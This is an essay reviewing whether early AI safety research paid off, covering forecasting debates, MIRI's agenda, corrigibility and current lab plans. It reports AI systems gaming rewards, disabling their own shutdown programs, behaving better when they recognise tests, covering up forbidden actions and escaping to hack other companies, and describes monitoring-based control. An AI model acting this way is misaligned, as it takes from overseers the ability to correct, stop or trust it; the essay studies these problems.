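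Alexander's main answer was that the early work is philosophical. Researchers could look for problems that affect whole classes of minds; nobody was proposing to write a conscience in 2015 and install it in an AI in 2075. One such problem is wireheading, in which a system that learns from rewards finds a way to trigger the reward directly and stops doing its task. People given a button that stimulates electrodes in the reward centres of their brains have pressed it thousands of times an hour. Alexander also recalled hearing of a program that evolved by trial and error until it set its own score to an absurdly high number. He would have been astonished if no future AIs learned from rewards or made decisions mathematically, though they might have a design that nobody could foresee.

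This weakens the punch-card objection. Turing could not have guessed the details of modern hacking, but he might have seen that a machine that executes any instruction will also execute an intruder's. It is less clear how much such an insight helps, because recognizing a problem is much easier than solving it, and Alexander's examples are mostly of recognizing problems.

He also explained why our descendants could not simply solve the problem once AI was close. An AI might behave well while people could shut it down, then turn on them once they couldn't, so tests on weaker systems would give false comfort. Progress from human-level to superhuman AI might take only days or months. Even without such surprises, hard problems take time. Philosophers had worked on Pascal's wager for 345 years without finding a general solution to the puzzle of how to treat tiny chances of enormous rewards, and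 the survey's median date was only 25 years away. But this example also weakens the case for starting early, since a problem still unsolved after three centuries may not be solved in another 25 years either.

Robin Hanson disagreed with nearly all of this. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, he said it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and resources already spent would no longer be available. He expected to see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. He rejected the idea that AI would arrive very suddenly and in one place, which would have been a reason to prepare in advance.

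In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a June 2022 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson added that people have usually learned to control a system by seeing in detail how it performs real tasks, and that planning far ahead of that detail achieves little. He also pointed out that money invested now would pay for far more analysis later. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his comparison with the year 1500, when people could have done little to prepare to control much later inventions. It answers that software might quickly become far more capable than any human organisation, and calls this a huge crux.

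Hanson and Alexander disagree mainly about whether AI will develop gradually, with its faults visible early. If it does, people can learn from concrete systems and lose little by waiting. If AI develops suddenly or its faults stay hidden, the detail that Hanson wants to wait for will come too late or be misleading. Even then, early theorists need to be right about how such an AI would work, and nearsightedness makes that difficult.

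### How far ahead people can see

The argument so far depends on how poorly people forecast decades ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a 2019 study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser examined past attempts to forecast ten or more years ahead. He learned little from them, because many were too vague to score, few came with probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline to show whether a correct forecast had been difficult or easy. His study therefore leaves open whether long-range forecasting works.

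In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored some forecasts that avoid these faults. Experts had given probabilities in 1988 and 1997 for events up to 25 years away. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore help over decades on some questions, but the researchers deliberately chose things that, unlike AI, change slowly.

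Forecasts about AI itself have changed a great deal. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) reproduces a graph of forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, in which the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. The passing of time accounts for 5 years of that fall, and forecasters changing their minds accounts for the other 40. A survey of AI researchers also found that their timelines had shortened by about 30% between 2022 and 2023.

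Early researchers have to guess what kind of AI people will build, and a wrong guess about that is a worse problem than a wrong date. During the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky remarked that neural networks were still around "but they lost, right?" Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky answered that the newer kind was more transparent and had a better theoretical basis. Neural networks later became the basis of today's leading systems, so he had misjudged a technology that already existed.

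### The argument in 2026

In 2014, Ord mainly warned against doing specific research too early. By 2026, he worried that people who expected AI very soon were neglecting work that takes years to produce results. His median date for AI that transforms the world was 2038, and he gave an 80% chance that it would come between 3 and 100 years after 2026. He argued that nobody should plan around a single date, and that waiting until the date was more certain would leave time only for crude responses.

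Ord gave the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. This is the factor 1 − q from the worked example, applied to a project that starts now but has its effect later. The 20% loss is small compared with the differences between projects, since someone's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guessed that an option taking five to ten years would still be the best one about half the time.

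He also added a point missing in 2014, that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later. Direct work on them now therefore gets an extra multiplier, which in some cases outweighs the risk that slower work arrives too late. The same reasoning makes a larger than d in the second formula, and it makes his old estimate of a tenth look too low for at least some early research.

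Ord's favourite examples of slow work are still about growth. Ten years earlier, he had not understood what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field Dafoe was trying to found. It now has hundreds of practitioners. Giving What We Can, which Ord launched with William MacAskill in 2009 to encourage donations, has more than 10,000 members. Ord chose these successes himself, so they show what growth can achieve but not how often it does.

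Also in 2026, a curator on the Effective Altruism Forum reopened discussion of Ord's 2014 essay, asking whether the movement should have spent the past decade building up more money, power, general expertise and members. One respondent considered the movement a marked success and was reluctant to criticise it too much, but thought it still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems and had repeatedly depleted its sources of growth. Another wanted more investment in recruitment. These few comments can't settle the question, but they show that some people in the movement think it followed Ord's advice too little.

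Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a different case for broad measures. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which it transforms society will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may find new drugs much faster while clinical trials still take years. They therefore want to reform institutions, including those that regulate drug testing, and to study how to do it well. They see making AI safe by design as only one of many defences. They think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

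In 2013 Muehlhauser treated better institutions as a fallback if P was true. Kapoor and colleagues arrive at a similar policy without relying on P. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so society would need other defences even if some developers made their own systems safe.

But institutions are slow to reform, so this plan also depends on timing. There should be time for it to work if Kapoor and colleagues are right that human organisations limit the pace of change. If AI can get around that limit, reform may come too late, and research on making the AI itself safe would matter more.

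## How early AI safety work fared after deep learning

When Muehlhauser and Sinick began their project, most people in the debate assumed there was plenty of time. Muehlhauser's version of the objection placed AI in the second half of the century. The following year, Soares and Fallenstein described smarter-than-human AI as "likely to be decades away", and the survey Ord cited had a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, has since made those dates look late. It has also made it possible to partly check whether the early safety work was useful.

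### Less time than expected

Nobody can score the old forecasts yet, because their dates haven't passed. The writer Benjamin Todd scored more recent ones against the previous 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Todd had expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was more than most forecasters expected, but AI had reached 94% by September.

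The largest error was about open problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, which would be about 28 years early.

A few people overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI automating its own development and reaching superintelligence within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised their estimate to about 75% when more data came in. Todd also notes that forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far.

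In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's safety team consider it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. That would be only 16 years after MIRI's research agenda, and anyone who had put off safety research until close to 2040 would have started too late. This supports MIRI's decision to start early but counts against its choice of subject, because AI that arrives soon will probably resemble existing AI, and MIRI deliberately based its mathematics on very few assumptions about how people would build AI.

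### What MIRI's mathematics was for

Soares and Fallenstein started from the fact that a system can pass its tests and still do something its designers never imagined. In one experiment, an evolutionary search algorithm was used to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. To be confident about a far more capable system, they argued, people would need a precise account of the problem it was solving, and then an explanation of why the system would solve it. MIRI worked on the account of the problem, while the explanation had to wait for real systems.

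Their starting point was an ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. It considers every computer program that could be generating what it sees, and gives the shorter programs more weight:

weight of a program ∝ 2^(−length in bits)

A program ten bits shorter than another therefore starts with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the other's weight. The predictor discards the programs that contradict its observations and combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights. No computer could run this method, since there are infinitely many programs, but it defines exactly what a good predictor should approximate.

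Solomonoff's method also assumes a predictor that observes the world from outside, whereas a real AI is part of the world and runs on hardware that it can affect. MIRI wanted a theory for that case, and wanted to know how to give such an AI a goal. For example, its designers might want it to make diamond, which they define as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. If the AI's model of the world uses quantum physics and contains no atoms as such, it needs some way to find the diamond in its model. Other parts of the programme covered how an AI should make decisions, how it should reason about mathematical facts it has no time to prove, and how it could trust a more intelligent successor.

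These results are hard to apply to a neural network because engineers don't write down its hypotheses or its goal. They adjust billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and anything that works like a belief or a goal is somewhere in those numbers. A theory of how an ideal agent should pursue diamond doesn't help them find out what a particular network is pursuing.

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, reached a similar conclusion in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, and that people who didn't understand the AI they were building might cause a catastrophe. But he knew of no case in which a complete theory of ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. Even if someone could describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor, he doubted that the description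 would explain how the network worked or might fail.

Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that MIRI's programme would help significantly if it matured and people did little other safety research. He lowered this to around 10% to account for the other research. He thought training AI on human examples and feedback was more promising. He was also influenced by reviews of five MIRI papers that seven computer science professors and a graduate student had written for Open Philanthropy. The reviews suggested that the work had little potential compared with other safety research. He didn't treat this as conclusive, because philosophers had also mostly ignored MIRI's decision theory, which he considered a very significant advance.

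Much of Dewey's remaining hope for the programme depended on advanced AI turning out unlike the systems of 2017. Today's leading systems are still neural networks, so that hope has presumably shrunk. Developers now routinely train language models on human feedback, so Dewey judged well which research people would use, but this doesn't show that the method will keep a much more capable AI safe.

### MIRI changes course

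MIRI had already tried to prepare for deep learning. Its 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* set out a second agenda, which assumed that future AI would look like a more powerful version of existing machine learning and might arrive within a couple of decades. One problem on the agenda was how to make a system detect when its training hasn't settled a question. For example, training a system only on house cats and dogs doesn't settle whether a lion counts as a cat, so the system should ask.

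The talk describes a method called "Knows What It Knows" learning. The learner keeps a set of models that have fitted the data well so far. Given a new example, it answers if the models' predictions agree to within a margin ε. Otherwise it asks a person and uses the reply to narrow the set. It fails if it ever gives an answer that is wrong by more than ε, and it must also avoid asking too often.

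Researchers can prove that this works with high probability if the set of models is small or very simple and includes the correct model. Neither condition is realistic for a large neural network learning about the real world. The agenda's questions therefore suited deep learning, but its mathematics did not apply to the systems people were building.

In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to a third programme, most of it unpublished. Its researchers looked for new foundations for AI that would avoid methods like gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments by which engineers train neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Nate Soares, who was then running the organisation, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the fault lay with the team, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. His judgement concerned only the programme begun in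 2017, though people often apply it to all of MIRI's research. A few researchers carried on with the earlier mathematics.

In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research because it no longer expected the field to make AI safe in time. The median estimate in an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers was nine years until AGI. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI expressed more hope for an agreement between governments to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. That December, MIRI (2024) wrote that progress had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

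Not everyone accepted this reasoning. Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, thought research remained its greater strength in the longer run. One reader of the update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions. If so, their failure is weak evidence that the problem is too hard. They may have shared a mistaken assumption, as physicists did when they spent decades looking for the ether.

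MIRI moved from its technical plan to another targeted intervention, an agreement to prevent one particular event, rather than to the broad interventions that Muehlhauser expected if Proposition P was true. It gave up on the technical plan because it thought too little time was left, not because it had come to doubt that targeted plans can work.

### Shutdown

The 2014 agenda has fared better as a list of problems than as a source of solutions. One of the problems was corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Wiener had worried in 1960 about machines too fast for anyone to stop. Soares and Fallenstein gave a more specific reason for concern, which is that an AI has an incentive by default to resist correction, because it can achieve almost any goal better with more resources and no interference.

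MIRI's 2016 talk illustrates this with a robot that makes sandwiches. If it simply makes one, it has a 99.9% chance of success, and there is some risk that a person will switch it off first. If it prevents this, it might raise the chance to 99.9999%. The gain is tiny:

0.999999 − 0.999 = 0.000999

But a robot that cares only about the sandwich has no reason to give it up. Its designers could penalize it for interfering with people, and any penalty above 0.000999 would be enough. The hard part is defining interference in a way that a clever machine can't get around. MIRI also considered building an AI that stops looking for better plans once it has a 99.9% chance of success.

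In 2025 researchers at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tried something similar with language models in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. They gave the models simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. The models could disable the shutdown program, and several leading ones, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes did so even when instructed not to interfere. In some versions this happened in up to 97% of runs.

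The result does not show that the models wanted to survive. Developers train them heavily to finish tasks, and they may have treated the shutdown as one more obstacle. But MIRI's argument predicts this, since the sandwich robot doesn't care about survival either.

By 2026 the problem had also appeared outside experiments. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Their account appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a review of the year since their book on the dangers of superhuman AI was published.

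People still disagree about whether a very capable AI could be corrigible. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a 2024 forum discussion, attributes to Yudkowsky the view that a superintelligence must care about future states of the world, and will therefore resist anyone who tries to change its goals. The main reply is that it could also have other goals, and if its first goal is to follow instructions, it would treat an order to shut down as just another instruction. Palisade's models sometimes resisted shutdown despite being told to allow it, so training an AI to follow instructions has not yet made it do so reliably.

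Even without MIRI's early work, machine-learning researchers would surely have noticed a model disabling its own shutdown program, but they are less likely to have studied the problem before any model could do it. Dewey reported in 2017 that researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley were publishing work on corrigibility, and that the topic interested them far more than MIRI's theories of ideal reasoning. MIRI's early work therefore probably brought the research forward by some years, though nobody has yet turned that research into a dependable remedy.

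### Behaving well during tests

Soares and Fallenstein also argued, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that punishing an AI for trying to take control might only teach it to deceive its programmers until it could succeed. Scott Alexander made a similar point in 2015. If they were right, an AI's good behaviour in tests would be poor evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

Anthropic ran into a version of this problem in 2025 with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers then identified a pattern of activity inside the network that accompanied this recognition, and subtracted it while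 the model was running. The rate rose to about 8%. The correction was only partial, so the model could behave worse still when it does not think it is being tested.

This confirms that a model may behave better when it believes someone is testing it, but not the more alarming part of the prediction, that an AI would do so as part of a plan to seize power later. Without planning anything, a model could learn from its training to behave its best in certain situations that look artificial.

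Machine-learning researchers would probably have found the problem without MIRI. A score of exactly 0% is suspicious, and any company that depends on its tests has a reason to find out why they stopped working. The method that exposed the problem came from studying trained networks, and nobody could have studied a model like this one in 2014. But Anthropic's founders already took these ideas seriously. Amodei, its head, had taken part in the 2013 debate with MIRI, and in 2016 he and Steinhardt helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an agenda for studying such problems in existing systems. It is hard to find a group of researchers who had not encountered the early arguments, so what would have happened without MIRI remains uncertain.

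### Specifying human values

MIRI's third problem was how to specify good goals. Soares and Fallenstein thought "beneficial" was so hard to define that an AI would have to learn what it means. Language models have since learned a great deal about human values from ordinary text, although nobody trained them to solve MIRI's problem.

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this undercut the early worry. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could judge whether an outcome was good about as well as most people could. If the difficulty was producing a function that captures human judgement, he thought developers were close to having one. He didn't claim that AI was now safe, or that MIRI had expected a superintelligence not to know what people value.

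Yudkowsky and others on MIRI's side replied that Barnett had misunderstood the argument. They said they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the difficulty was making it act on them. Yudkowsky's early work provides some evidence for this. A participant in the 2024 forum discussion quotes a 2004 paper in which he ranked three problems by difficulty. He placed choosing something good for the AI to do in the middle, and ranked designing a system with stable goals that would not automatically wipe out humanity as the hardest.

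However, the 2014 agenda listed the formal specification of good goals as one of three "formidable challenges", and a reader could reasonably conclude that MIRI expected this to be much harder than it has been. Barnett was right that this was good news, but it left the larger problem open, as MIRI argued. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could identify the most ethical action well enough to pass its tests, but behaved worse when researchers made it less aware that it was being tested.

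Google DeepMind's plan reflects the same distinction. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, though they use "knowingly" very broadly. In a typical case, the system already understands what the developer wanted. The counterfactual is clearer here than for the other two ideas, because companies built language models for other reasons and would have discovered how well the models understand human values even without MIRI.

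### How laboratories plan now

Shah and colleagues face the question Muehlhauser asked in 2013, but have less time to answer it. They write that people must decide how to prevent severe harms before those harms occur, so research has to begin before there is clear evidence of the danger. To that extent, they side with MIRI against Karnofsky and Hanson.

But they plan only a short way ahead. They considered approaches that might provide stronger theoretical guarantees, but were not sure these would be ready in time. Their own approach relies mainly on measures that fit existing training methods, and is meant to be "anytime", meaning that developers could put it into practice quickly if they had to. It covers AI that performs as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They leave new risks from superintelligence for later.

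The first line of defence is to train the model well, with other AI systems helping people to judge its work. The second is to assume that this has failed and treat the model like an employee who might be a spy, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. This idea comes from computer security and draws little on theories of ideal agents.

Shah and colleagues' plan depends on AI improving without large sudden jumps, so that researchers can find their mistakes on one generation of models before the next arrives. The plan allows for very fast progress, even a runaway feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, as long as no single step is too large. If a step is too large, they expect to have missed some major problem. Hanson and Alexander disagreed about much the same question of whether AI would improve in sudden jumps.

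Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have shortened their plans too. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had turned from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to solving more immediate problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team, which had long aimed to understand fully how neural networks work, now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

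Lindsey gives practical reasons. Anthropic's models and others have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking." Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less from what they write. Ord's idea of nearsightedness suggests another advantage, that a team planning 18 months ahead can see fairly well which problems it will face. But research that needs many successive steps may never begin if every project has to produce results that soon.

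Anthropic has also tried to gain time. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. The pause gives some support to Amodei's 2013 suggestion that people would take safety seriously once AI was close, but it applies to releasing models, not developing them, and binds only one company.

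Some researchers still prepare for a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) argues that human intelligence comes mainly from a single learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that this algorithm is different from language models and more powerful. He has worked on the dangers of AI built on such an algorithm since 2019. If he is right, many of the methods that laboratories have adapted to language models may not work on their successors. But he has no such system to experiment on, so he has to guess how it will work, much as MIRI did in 2014.
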